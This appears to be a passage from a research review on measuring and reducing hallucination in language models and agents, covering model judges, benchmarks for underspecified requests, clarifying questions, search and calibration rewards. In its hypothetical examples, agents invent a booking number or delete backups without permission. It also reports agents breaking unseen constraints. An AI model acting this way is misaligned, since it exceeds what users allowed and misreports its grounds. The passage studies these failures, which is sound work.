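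Wrong labels limit what any test can show. If half of the answers are hallucinations and 10% of the labels on each side are wrong at random, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.90. A detector that shared the labels' mistakes could score higher. Chen and colleagues found that errors in training labels do more damage when they are concentrated in certain kinds of examples than when they are random. This is worrying because tired annotators and model judges both tend to make mistakes on hard cases.

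A reasonable answer can also differ from the reference answer when the question is ambiguous, as in the FACTS question about when a locomotive "was introduced", or when the answer key is outdated. More human labels would not necessarily help, because the annotators would judge against the same faulty key.

### How far to trust a model judge

Both studies of word-matching graders recommend model judges instead. In *The Illusion of Progress*, three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers, many of them chosen because ROUGE-L, a word-matching grader, and GPT-4o-mini, the model judge, disagreed about them. The published percentages imply that people considered 70 of the answers wrong. ROUGE-L flagged 167 answers, including 67 of those 70. GPT-4o-mini also caught 67 of the 70 but flagged only 91 answers in total. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o-mini scored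 0.72 against the human ratings and ROUGE-L scored 0.14.

The judge was much better, but it still flagged 24 answers that people accepted. It would have reported a hallucination rate of 46% of all answers, while people found 35%. The gap would probably be smaller for ordinary answers, since the sample contained so many disputed cases. Still, a judge can be useful for ranking detectors even if it gives a misleading hallucination rate.

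The study also counted every refusal to answer as a hallucination, in both the human labels and the judge's, a practice that Kim and colleagues criticise. The judge therefore agreed with people partly because both followed this disputed rule.

Santilli and colleagues collected judgements from four people on each of 450 answers and likewise found that model judges agreed best with the human judgements. They warn against using the same model as both the judge and part of the detector, because the two may make the same mistakes. A similar problem could arise if the style in which a model states its confidence makes the judge more likely to mark its answer correct.

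These conditions are favorable for a judge because it only has to compare a short answer with a correct one. Judges do worse when they have to find the truth in a longer text, as the FACTS document test and *AgentHallu* showed. Agreement on trivia questions is therefore weak evidence that a judge can supervise an agent.

Although model judges performed poorly on documents, Chen and colleagues found an ordinary one competitive with specialised detectors. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), which tests whether detectors can mark the exact words that are wrong, found that judges prompted to reason were more consistent across tasks than trained detectors. The trained detectors often did well on material similar to their training data but much worse on other material. For an agent that moves between emails, web pages and code, a consistent judge may be the safer choice, though a person would still have to check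 a sample of its verdicts.

### One score or several

Because so much can go wrong, a common definition and a common test look attractive. *OpenHalDet* (2026) uses the same procedure for every detector, from generating and labelling the answers to calculating the scores, so one detector can't outscore another because of a more lenient grader. *SHAM-Bench* shows another advantage of a common test, since researchers saw the weakness of trained detectors only when they tested them in the same way on several tasks.

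A single well-known hallucination score would also give developers a reason to reduce false statements, if they choose their methods to raise prominent scores, as Kalai and colleagues believe. A developer could more easily ignore a long list of separate results, or advertise whichever one looked best.

Kim and colleagues want confabulations, semantic illusions and expressed uncertainty counted separately because they have different remedies. Suppose two models each give 30 wrong answers to 100 questions. That total doesn't show which remedy to try for either model. If 28 of the first model's errors are semantic illusions, its developer should try different prompts before paying for a search system. Changing the prompts will probably help the second model little if 25 of its errors are confabulations.

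Li and colleagues add that errors differ between fields. A wrong clinical reference and a distorted account of how school subjects build on one another need different checks, and a general classification may describe neither well. More fundamentally, *Mycelium* (2026) argues that the way researchers build a benchmark determines which errors it contains and which signals a detector can use. A score therefore supports claims only about similar material. Even *OpenHalDet* warns that its results do not certify a system as reliable or safe.

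Supporters of a common measure can fairly reply that separate figures need a common procedure too. The share of confabulations fell from 36% to 4% when the researchers added one instruction, and it also depends on the number of paraphrases. If two developers reported their "confabulation rate" without agreeing on the instructions and the number of paraphrases, their figures would be even harder to compare than totals.

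But a shared evaluation procedure does not require a single overall score, and the weighting behind such a score can favor certain systems. *SHAM-Bench* contains so much material like RAGTruth that detectors trained on RAGTruth have an advantage in the overall score. An overall score can also improve because a model admits ignorance more often, because it knows more, or because the test contains fewer hard questions, and each explanation supports a different conclusion.

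The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Kim and colleagues themselves ask researchers to adopt one strict definition, and *OpenHalDet* standardises the procedure without claiming that one number is enough. The evidence for a shared definition and procedure is strong because many results changed with the grader or the test set. The argument for a single total score depends mostly on incentives, and none of these studies tested whether developers respond better to one number than to several.

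The value of reporting confabulations and semantic illusions separately depends on whether their remedies differ in larger models. An experiment could test this by giving such models a good search tool and comparing how many errors of each type it corrects. If search corrected both equally well, most developers would have little reason to distinguish them.

The re-elicitation test would need adapting for agents, because researchers can't ask an agent to buy the same ticket in 30 different ways. They could instead freeze a run just before the purchase, as MIRAGE-Bench does, and reword the user's request in the saved context. If the agent booked a ticket to Portland, Oregon under some wordings but asked whether the user meant Maine under others, its error would resemble a semantic illusion. This would work only if the researchers already knew which Portland the user meant and none of the new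 wordings revealed it.

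## Experiments with underspecified requests

Rewording the Portland request cannot reveal which city the user meant, because the request does not contain that information. The agent can look for clues, ask, or guess. Researchers usually test what models do in this position by deleting information from a complete request, so that they know exactly what is missing.

### Four ways a request can fall short

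Some requests have several reasonable readings. For example, "Portland" could mean the city in Oregon or the one in Maine. The agent picks one reading and bases every later step on it, so the choice soon looks like something the user specified.

Other requests leave out a fact that the answer depends on. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A model that assumes 20 kg will answer 100 mg, which is correct arithmetic based on a made-up weight.

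A request can also contain a false premise. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a hotel booking they never made. The cancellation form needs a booking number, so an agent that accepts the premise may make one up.

Sometimes a user states a goal clearly but not its limits. For example, someone who asks an agent to free up disk space may not think to add that it must keep the old backups. If the agent deletes them, it has invented permission to do so. The agent may never mention that permission in writing, so a detector that checks its statements would have nothing to flag.

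In *Beyond Facts*, Hao, Yu and You (2025) offer a common description. Let C(q) be the set of requirements in a request q. Ideally, the response y would come from the distribution P(y | C(q)). In practice, the model often responds as if a requirement had been added, altered or left out, so y comes from P(y | Ĉ(q)), where Ĉ(q) is the changed set. They call this deviation "intent hallucination". The formula describes the model's behaviour and isn't evidence that the model contains such a set. But it fits agents well, because an added requirement often ends up in a plan or a tool call, and the model then treats it much like the user's own words when predicting what comes next.

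### Models answer questions that have no answer

AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. They come from 20 datasets and include some with missing details, unclear intentions or false premises. For three of the datasets, the researchers deleted everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. Kirichenko and colleagues count even a caveat or a remark that something is missing as abstention, but models from 2024 and early 2025 still did poorly on most of the datasets. Recall was almost perfect on one set of questions that nobody can answer and close to zero on one set of medical questions. Model size barely mattered, as the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 abstained about as well as the 8-billion-parameter version.

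Reasoning training reduced abstention by an average of 24% in two models, compared with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. When one of the reasoning models, s1.1, had more tokens to reason with, it solved more of the answerable problems but did not abstain more often on the unanswerable ones, and on one set it abstained less. Its reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from its final answer.

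*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on that information. The doubts about probes apply here too, because deleting a problem's context also changes simpler features, such as its length.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward causes the failure to abstain. They examined Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training, and found that abstention fell after the stage that rewarded checkable answers. We would expect this from Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading, although the result comes from only one family. A system prompt that described when not to answer raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, so part of the failure is default behavior that instructions can change.

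The 24% figure is too old to apply to current models. Developers have since greatly reduced confident errors on recall questions, as the AA-Omniscience results show. But a model can learn to decline to answer when a fact is obscure without learning to notice when a question is missing a number needed to answer it.

Hao and colleagues asked models to summarise and compare three articles but supplied only two. A good response would point out the missing article and then stop or ask. GPT-4o gave a fully satisfactory response in 6% of cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 9%, and Mistral 7B, a far smaller model, in 11%. In a related task, models had to judge how well a response used an article to answer a query. When part of the material was missing, they often judged how well the response summarised the article instead. The tested models date from 2024, and one of them, GPT-4o, also graded the responses.

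### Finding the question to ask

An agent that notices a gap still has to work out which detail would close it. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, tested this with problems that lack a single fact. In their simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the user wants to know how many are left. If x₀ is the number she started with, x₁ the number she ate and y the number left, then

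y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1

The answer depends on x₀, so the model should ask for its value. Asking about x₁ would be useless because the request already gives its value. A problem is underspecified in this sense if its constraints and known values do not determine the target. An ambiguous request differs because each of its readings may be a complete problem with its own answer.

The table shows how often the models chose correctly from a list of questions without examples or special prompting. It also shows the result for a simple search program that worked backwards from the goal for up to five steps.

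| | Logic | Planning | Mathematics in equations | Mathematics in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 96.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 94.7% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 96.7% | 86.8% |
| Search program | 80.6% | 27.2% | 100% | 100% |

The mathematics problems were easier partly because they had three or four choices on average, compared with 38 for the logic problems. But weak reasoning alone doesn't explain the poor results in logic. On the logic problems whose complete version GPT-4o could solve, it chose the right question only 27.4% of the time. Limiting the planning problems in the same way raised its accuracy from 24.5% to 33.4%. When "not sure" was an option in the planning problems, models tended not to choose it.

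Newer models have replaced all of these. The task is also easier with a list of choices than it is for an agent, which has to think of the question itself.

### When the details arrive later

Users often supply missing details without being asked once they see the model has gone wrong. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models use such corrections. They split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message.

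In one problem, Jay needs 60 snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that receives the melting rate last may already have answered "three hours", which it then has to correct.

The experiment covered 15 models and 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including code, database queries and summaries, in more than 200,000 conversations. Performance was 39% lower on average when the details arrived one at a time. When the same pieces arrived in a single message, models kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instructions did little harm by itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.4 on code with the original instructions, 95.7 with the pieces in one message and 68.1 with the pieces spread over a conversation.

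Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The models' best attempts were only 16% worse, but the gap between their good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. Laban and colleagues attribute this partly to models that answer too early, fill in missing details, and then rely on their own earlier answers. Repeating all the previous details in every message raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks only from 59.1 to 65.3, compared with 93.0 when the model had the full instructions from the start.

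The simulated user volunteered less than many people would, and nobody told the models that more details were coming. But each conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so the models had several chances. The newest models tested date from the first half of 2025. If the pattern still holds, an agent should ask for missing details before it starts, because if it guesses first, the user's later answer may not fully replace the guess.

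### Do coding agents ask?

Most experiments with agents that can ask questions are about software. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten 500 bug reports by removing details such as error messages and code. Agents then received either the full or the shortened report and could question a simulated user who had the full one.

Agents almost never asked questions when their instructions didn't mention asking. The table shows the results when the instructions did. The neutral version told the agent it could ask if anything was unclear, while the strong version called questions critical to success. A question was missed if the agent had the shortened report and did not ask, and needless if it had the full report and asked anyway.

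| Model | Missed, neutral | Needless, neutral | Missed, strong | Needless, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When strongly encouraged to ask questions, Llama rarely failed to ask a necessary one, but only because it asked about nearly everything. *CLEAT* (2026) therefore measures both how often an agent asks about vague requests and how accurately it decides whether to ask. It finds that methods with similar asking rates can differ substantially in accuracy.

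Newer models still seem to ask too few questions when left to decide whether to ask. *CONTRA* (2026) tested coding agents built on models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reports that methods that leave this decision to the model often miss necessary questions. An older method, which writes several candidate programs and generates questions where they behave differently, asks many unnecessary questions.

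Agents can complete far more tasks when they ask about unclear requirements. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks based on paid jobs from Upwork, a platform for freelancers. The agents were told to question a simulated client before writing any code. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without questions, 49% with them, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. The scores without questions probably exaggerate the harm of not asking, because the tests required particular commands and data formats, so an agent that guessed a sensible alternative would fail.

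Asking the client questions also did not prevent every error. When the researchers later asked the models about initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained, the models gave wrong answers for 2.8% to 6.4% of them, depending on the model.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 tasks, each in seven versions, one complete and six with an ambiguous or missing goal, context or constraint. It did not require agents to ask clarifying questions. Five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted the tasks in each of four harnesses (the software that manages an agent's context and tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

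Unclear goals lowered the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear context made agents use an average of about 66,600 more tokens per run without making them more successful. Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but lowered compliance with the constraints by 73.0 points, so agents usually finished the job but broke rules they had not fully seen.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have achieved with

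J′ = (1 − C) · J + C · F

where J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if not, C is 1 if the agent asked a question, and F is the same agent's success rate on the complete version of the task. A question therefore raises the estimate only if the agent asked it in a run that was doing worse than its runs with complete information. By this estimate, answers would have rescued some unfinished work but left most violations in place. Since complete information improved compliance so much, agents must seldom have asked in the runs where they broke a rule. This makes sense, because an agent that doesn't know what to produce gets stuck and has a reason to ask, whereas a missing limit doesn't stop it from working.

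Request rates varied more between harnesses than between models, so a question such as "Does GPT-5.6 Sol ask enough?" has no single answer.

Agents also overlook technical details. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares what agents established before coding with a checked list of what they needed to know. Agents did best on general intent and scope, but OpenAI's Codex, averaged over six models, captured only about 42% of the necessary information about code structure and the meaning of the data.

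There is little evidence beyond opinion on the newest models. The blogger behind thezvi wrote in late November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. But the same post quotes an analyst who says the model's alignment score rose by a large amount on one benchmark, partly because it asks for permission before acting. Both can be true, since an agent might need to ask about more than permission to act.

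Current coding agents appear to ask clarifying questions too rarely unless instructed to, and they especially neglect questions about limits. The clearest cases of asking too often come from older models and from methods designed to generate questions. It is less clear whether these patterns hold for agents that book travel or handle email.

### The price of a question

An agent should ask a clarifying question when guessing has a higher expected penalty than asking. Suppose the Portland request has two readings with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the penalty is 10 for a wrong booking and 1 for a question. Choosing the likelier reading has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the agent should ask. An overconfident agent that puts the probabilities at 95% and 5% calculates an expected penalty of only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so it guesses, although the true figure is still 3. Over 100 such requests,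 it would expect a total penalty of 50 but incur about 300, compared with 100 if it had asked every time.

In general, if p is the probability of the likelier reading, L the cost of a wrong action and q the cost of a question, the agent should ask when

(1 − p) · L > q, or p < 1 − q/L

With the costs above, the threshold is 90%. If a wrong booking costs 100 because the ticket is non-refundable, the threshold rises to 99%. When the stakes are high, then, the agent's confidence needs to be accurate near the top of the scale. In Sánchez's document test, GPT-5.6 Sol reported confidence in that range for nearly all its answers, but about a fifth of them were wrong.

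The formula also shows which gaps an agent can safely fill by itself. If the wrong seat means a loss of 0.5 for the traveller, even a coin toss has an expected loss of only 0.25, so the agent should pick a seat itself.

Better calibration will not help an agent that does not consider Maine as a possible reading. It has only one reading, so p is 1 and asking seems unnecessary. The calculation also assumes that the answer always prevents a wrong booking. If one wrong booking in ten would go ahead despite the answer, asking costs 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3, which is still less than 3.

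Experiments have tested parts of this calculation. Several found overconfidence, and SWE-Clar found that answers can be very valuable. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents 69 families of tasks based on real incidents in live computer systems. It varied how clear the instruction was, how clearly it identified the target, and the stakes, measured by how far the damage could spread. An unclear target was the main reason that agents acted on the wrong thing, but signs of wider possible damage had only a weak effect on their behaviour. Under the formula, higher stakes should make an agent more cautious. These agents may have ignored the stakes, or been so sure of their reading that the stakes made no difference.

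To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to know how likely the agent thought each interpretation of the request was. Ambig-SWE, SWE-Clar and AM-Bench did not record these probabilities or specify how much to weigh the user's time. An experiment could state a penalty for asking a question and another for making a mistake, have the agent list the possible interpretations with their probabilities, and then gradually raise the penalty for a mistake. An agent that is merely overconfident would start asking questions at the threshold implied by its own probabilities. If it never started, something other than overconfidence would be the cause, perhaps training that rewards finished work.

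### The case against asking

People use agents to save effort, and each question they have to answer reduces that saving. *ClarEval* (2026) criticises coding agents that ask one question after another, and recommends that training penalise excessive turns so that agents learn to anticipate several gaps at once. In Ambig-SWE, Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six questions per task when it had to ask, while Claude Sonnet 4 asked roughly four and obtained nearly as much information. The Claude model read the code first and asked only about what it could not find there. DeepSeek-V2 asked about implementation details that a user often wouldn't know.

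Asking a question is most disruptive when nobody is there to answer it. An agent that starts work in the evening and stops at midnight to ask about Portland may waste the whole night. If this raises the penalty for asking from 1 to 5, guessing is the better choice at odds of 70 to 30. An agent can reduce this problem by collecting its questions and asking them at the start, when the user is often still paying attention. In the client conversations behind SWE-Clar, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange.

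Many users also want the agent to choose a sensible default. Someone who writes "nothing too pricey" has chosen not to name a figure and would probably be annoyed if the agent asked for one.

An agent can instead state its assumption and carry on: "I'm assuming Portland, Oregon. Tell me if that's wrong." Suppose reading this costs the user 0.2 and they catch four out of five mistakes. The expected cost is 0.2 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.8, slightly less than the cost of a question. But if the agent has already bought a non-refundable ticket, the notice comes too late and a wrong booking costs 100. The expected cost is then 0.2 + 0.3 × 100 = 30.2. Stated assumptions therefore suit drafts, searches and other work the user can undo, but the agent should wait for a reply before making a payment or deleting anything.

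### When a reasonable reading counts as an error

Benchmarks score stated assumptions differently. AbstentionBench treats a caveat as abstention, the desired result. Hao and colleagues found that some models openly described a missing article as hypothetical before discussing it, and counted this as intent hallucination. AM-Bench counts only an explicit request for information or permission as clarification, so a stated assumption alone might not affect the score.

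Scoring against a single reference answer causes a similar problem. Suppose 30 of 100 test requests have two equally reasonable readings, and the answer key accepts only one. A model that picks a reading at random and makes no other mistakes will be marked wrong about 15 times. If every mismatch counts as a hallucination, the model's reported hallucination rate will be about 15%, even though it may have said nothing false. A model that asks for clarification on all 30 requests could score even worse if the test gives no credit for questions.

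One of Hao and colleagues' own examples shows how easily this happens. Someone asks for Spanish explorers who sailed round the world, and GPT-4o names Magellan, noting that he was born in Portugal but sailed under the Spanish flag. The paper counts this as ignoring the word "Spain", but a person could reasonably call a captain in Spanish service a Spanish explorer. (Magellan is a poor answer for another reason, since he died before the voyage was over.)

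AM-Bench scores every version of a task against the full set of rules, including those the agent never saw. In one version of a scheduling task, the instructions prohibit clearly secret material but describe profile-reading tools as resources for the job. An agent that believes this description can break a hidden rule without inventing anything. The 73-point fall in compliance is therefore a good measure of how far agents' actions departed from what the user wanted, but not of how often they hallucinated.

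Researchers can avoid the problem by removing ambiguity from their tests. *SpecBench* (2026) notes that the main coding benchmarks assume a perfect specification, so that the work can be checked with fixed tests. *QuestBench* discarded mathematics problems that its annotators interpreted differently from the original answer. This makes the scores more reliable but leaves out the ambiguous requests that cause trouble in practice.

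Tests built from deliberately incomplete requests may not reflect ordinary work. Vijayvargiya and colleagues used shortened fault reports because naturally vague ones had no verified complete version for comparison. The shortened reports contained fewer code snippets and error messages than real vague reports do, so the gaps may have been easier to notice.

A fairer scoring rule would accept any reading that fits the request and the available evidence, as long as the agent states which one it chose, and would record questions separately from errors. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* already does some of this. It distinguishes actions on the wrong target from actions that go too far, and records whether an agent that did nothing had asked, refused, postponed the task or returned nothing. Under the fairer rule, booking a trip to Oregon would not count as a hallucination if the agent had told the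 user it was assuming Oregon, but the promise of free cancellation still would.

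## Trials of ways to prevent hallucination

The Portland agent could have avoided its unfounded promise of free cancellation by checking the hotel's terms. Looking things up is the most familiar remedy for hallucination. Developers can also train a model to report its confidence honestly, let it reason for longer, or have a second model check its work. The best way to test a remedy is to run the same model on the same tasks with and without it, and have an independent grader decide which statements are wrong. Many published trials fall short on either the comparison or the grading.

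### Web search and the sources it finds

Search works very well on short factual questions. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and about 3% of the benchmark's reference answers are thought to be wrong, so there is little room for improvement. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested search on questions that need long, detailed answers.

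The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. One is about the role of protein kinase inhibitors in cancer treatment, and another is a request for five Scala libraries that do a particular job. Half of the questions on research papers come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. The tested model gives three answers in each conversation. After each of the first two answers, a model playing the user writes a follow-up question based on the conversation so far. Every message to the tested model includes an instruction to cite a source for its factual claims.

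To save money, the researchers used only 100 conversations in each of the first three fields and took up to five claims from each answer, for at most 1,500 claims per field. For each claim, a judge based on GPT-5-mini searches the web, reads the source in full where it can, and checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check is a hallucination. For example, one model's answer cited a real paper for the claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge, but that paper requires answers that do not change over time.

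Programming answers seldom cite sources, so for these the judge reads the whole answer and counts it as hallucinated if its code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

The table shows hallucination rates for the two models that the researchers tested with and without search. The first three columns give percentages of checked claims, and the programming column gives percentages of answers.

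| | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, but the benefit depended heavily on the field and the model. In programming, search halved GPT-5.2's rate, but Opus 4.5's rose slightly. GPT-5.2's rate also rose slightly in law. Both increases were small enough that they could be due to chance.

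Other simple measures reduced hallucination less. Changing the randomness of the output made almost no difference. Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate was 60.0% at the lowest setting and 59.6% at a much higher one. Using a larger model helped more. Without search, the smallest GPT-5 model averaged 85.1% and the standard one 71.8%.

The 30% rate measures how often the cited evidence fails to support a claim, which can be much higher than the share of claims that are false. For legal claims, the judge is told to reject a citation if any detail is wrong, such as the year, and to reject a claim if the source supports only part of it. A true statement with a slightly wrong citation therefore counts as a hallucination. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* overstates the problem by describing the 30% as incorrect information "in nearly a third of all cases".

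The separate results of the two checks are more useful than the average. On research questions, search reduced Opus 4.5's reference failures from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims and its unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. Unsupported content includes claims that cite a nonexistent source, so subtracting the rate of reference failures from the rate of unsupported content gives roughly the share of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them.

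| Research questions, per 100 claims | Source missing or wrongly cited | Source real, claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 28.1 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search | 6.4 | 46.2 |

Giving GPT-5.2 search removed most of its bad references but hardly changed the number of real references attached to claims they don't support. These errors are harder to catch than invented references, because a reader who looks one up finds a real paper on the right subject and may not check whether it supports the claim.

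Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the judge could open from the search results but the models could not. Fan and colleagues observed that Claude cited encyclopedic sources more often and GPT retrieved more research papers. Opus 4.5 may therefore have done better partly because it chose pages it could read. An agent with a working PDF reader might close much of the gap, but this trial didn't include one.

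The judge seems reliable enough for differences of this size. Two postgraduates labelled about 120 claims from ten research answers, and the judge agreed with them on 97.0% of the reference checks and 87.9% of the content checks. The postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content checks. Any one rate could well be off by several points, but an error of that size could not produce a fall from 84% to 30%.

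Both models are from late 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. The two were agents only in the limited sense that they could run searches and use the results. They did not buy, delete or send anything.

Search also helps only if the agent looks up the right thing. The Portland agent searched for a conference but never looked up the cancellation terms, and it had no reason to if it didn't recognize that it lacked them. Agents may be more likely to miss such gaps when the subject is real but obscure. In a smaller experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about artworks and papers that do not exist and others about obscure real ones. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and to guess about the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that obscure items appear in the training data just enough to prompt a guess. If so, an agent that searches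 only when it is unsure will tend to skip the search for a small hotel whose name appeared once or twice in its training data.

### False references that come back later

In law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate rose as the HalluHard conversations went on. Fan and colleagues argue that the models were building on their own earlier mistakes, because each new answer takes the whole conversation as input. They counted how many of the incorrect references in the first answer to a research question appeared again later:

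- GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166, or 20%.
- GPT-5.2 with reasoning repeated 19 of 152, or 13%.
- Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256, or 4%.

These counts come from models without search. They show that a false reference can persist, but Opus 4.5 had too few repeats to explain much of its later error.

The questions may also affect the hallucination rate. In programming, the rate fell from turn to turn, which the researchers attribute to follow-ups that narrow the task from "build X" to "fix this function". By the same reasoning, follow-ups that ask for finer legal or medical detail could raise it, whatever the model wrote before. A cleaner test would correct the false references in the first answer before asking the second question, then compare the results with an uncorrected conversation.

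In an agent, a remedy works best if it acts before the error enters the agent's record of the task. A checker that reads only the final report cannot stop the agent from, for example, searching for hotels in the wrong city.

### Rewards for honest confidence

Search can supply a missing fact, but the model still has to notice that it is guessing. Some researchers try to train this directly by changing the reward. Under ordinary right-or-wrong training, the reward is y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* adds the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence p and the result:

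R = y − (p − y)²

Suppose a model gives two answers, one right and one wrong. The ordinary reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Under the new reward, if the model states 90% confidence in both, it gets 0.99 for the right answer and −0.81 for the wrong one. Lowering its stated confidence in the wrong answer to 30% raises the reward for that answer to −0.09, so the model gets more reward by telling the two apart.

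It also gains by being honest about a single answer. If the true chance of being right is π, the expected reward is

π − π(1 − p)² − (1 − π)p²

The average reward is highest when p = π, where it equals π². If a model has good grounds for a 70% belief in Oregon and a 30% belief in Maine, answering "Oregon" with 70% confidence scores 0.49 on average. Claiming certainty lowers this to 0.40, and answering "Maine" with 30% confidence scores 0.09. So the model scores highest by giving the likelier answer and stating its actual confidence. The first term, y, is needed because the Brier score alone would give the highest score to a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero.

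*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that this reward greatly improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on kinds of task that the training didn't cover. The result on those tasks is the most important, since ordinary training made calibration worse on them. Two 2026 papers on the same problem, one by Ma and colleagues and the other titled *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, support the same conclusion. The approach looks sound for questions whose answers can be checked.

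The reward does not teach a model to abstain, because π² is never negative and the model does at least as well by answering everything and attaching low confidence to its guesses. Someone then has to decide how to use those confidence figures. Suppose a calibrated model answers 60 questions with 95% confidence and 40 with 60%. It gets 81 right and 19 wrong. If the software withholds every answer below 75%, the errors fall from 19 to 3, but the user also loses 24 correct answers. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful an error is, as with the threshold scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose.

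Training can also make hallucination worse. Fan and colleagues cite earlier findings that reinforcement learning can make models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions, and that fine-tuning on human-written text can reduce accuracy when the text contains facts the model doesn't know.

The reward is also harder to compute for agents, because it depends on which answer was right. Mathematics problems come with an answer key, but a request to book a trip to "the Portland conference" has one only if the training data records which Portland each user meant. If the key always accepts Oregon, the model learns to be certain of Oregon, and its calibration on the training tasks will look excellent even if some users meant Maine.

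### Longer reasoning

Reasoning takes time and tokens, and HalluHard shows a modest benefit. Turning it on lowered the average hallucination rate from 58.8% to 53.8% for GPT-5.2 and from 71.8% to 64.8% for GPT-5. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one, with a rate of 76.8% compared with 75.8%. Most of GPT-5.2's improvement came from law, where its rate fell from 46.4% to 33.5%. On medical guidelines, its rate rose slightly, from 72.7% to 74.0%. This pattern makes sense if reasoning helps a model apply what it knows but can't recover a detail it never learned.

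More reasoning did not always improve results. The table shows the results for the legal questions, where the researchers varied the reasoning effort. The last column is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the rate by the number of claims checked.

| Model and effort | Hallucination rate | Claims checked | Hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, none | 46.4% | 1,267 | about 588 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 28.8% | 1,449 | about 417 |
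| GPT-5.2, medium | 33.5% | 1,472 | about 493 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 25.7% | 1,477 | about 380 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, low | 46.2% | 1,184 | about 547 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, medium | 44.7% | 1,389 | about 621 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 44.8% | 1,454 | about 651 |

Opus 4.5 had a slightly lower hallucination rate at high effort than at low effort, but its high-effort answers contained about a fifth more hallucinated claims because they made more claims overall. The true increase may be larger, since the judge checked at most five claims per answer. A lawyer who has to verify every citation would have had less work with the low-effort answers. For GPT-5.2, most of the improvement came from going from no reasoning to a little.

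In the programming tests, reasoning reduced the rate of invented packages and functions in R, Scala and Elixir, but in Python the rate rose from 28.7% to 34.7% for GPT-5 and from 22.7% to 30.0% for GPT-5.2. With roughly 150 answers per language, either rise alone could be due to chance, though chance is a slightly less likely explanation when both models' rates rose. The paper does not explain the increase.

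Reasoning also affected abstention differently across model families. On the short questions about obscure and invented items, GPT-5.2 abstained much more often with reasoning, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues had found that reasoning training reduced abstention, but that evidently doesn't hold for every model.

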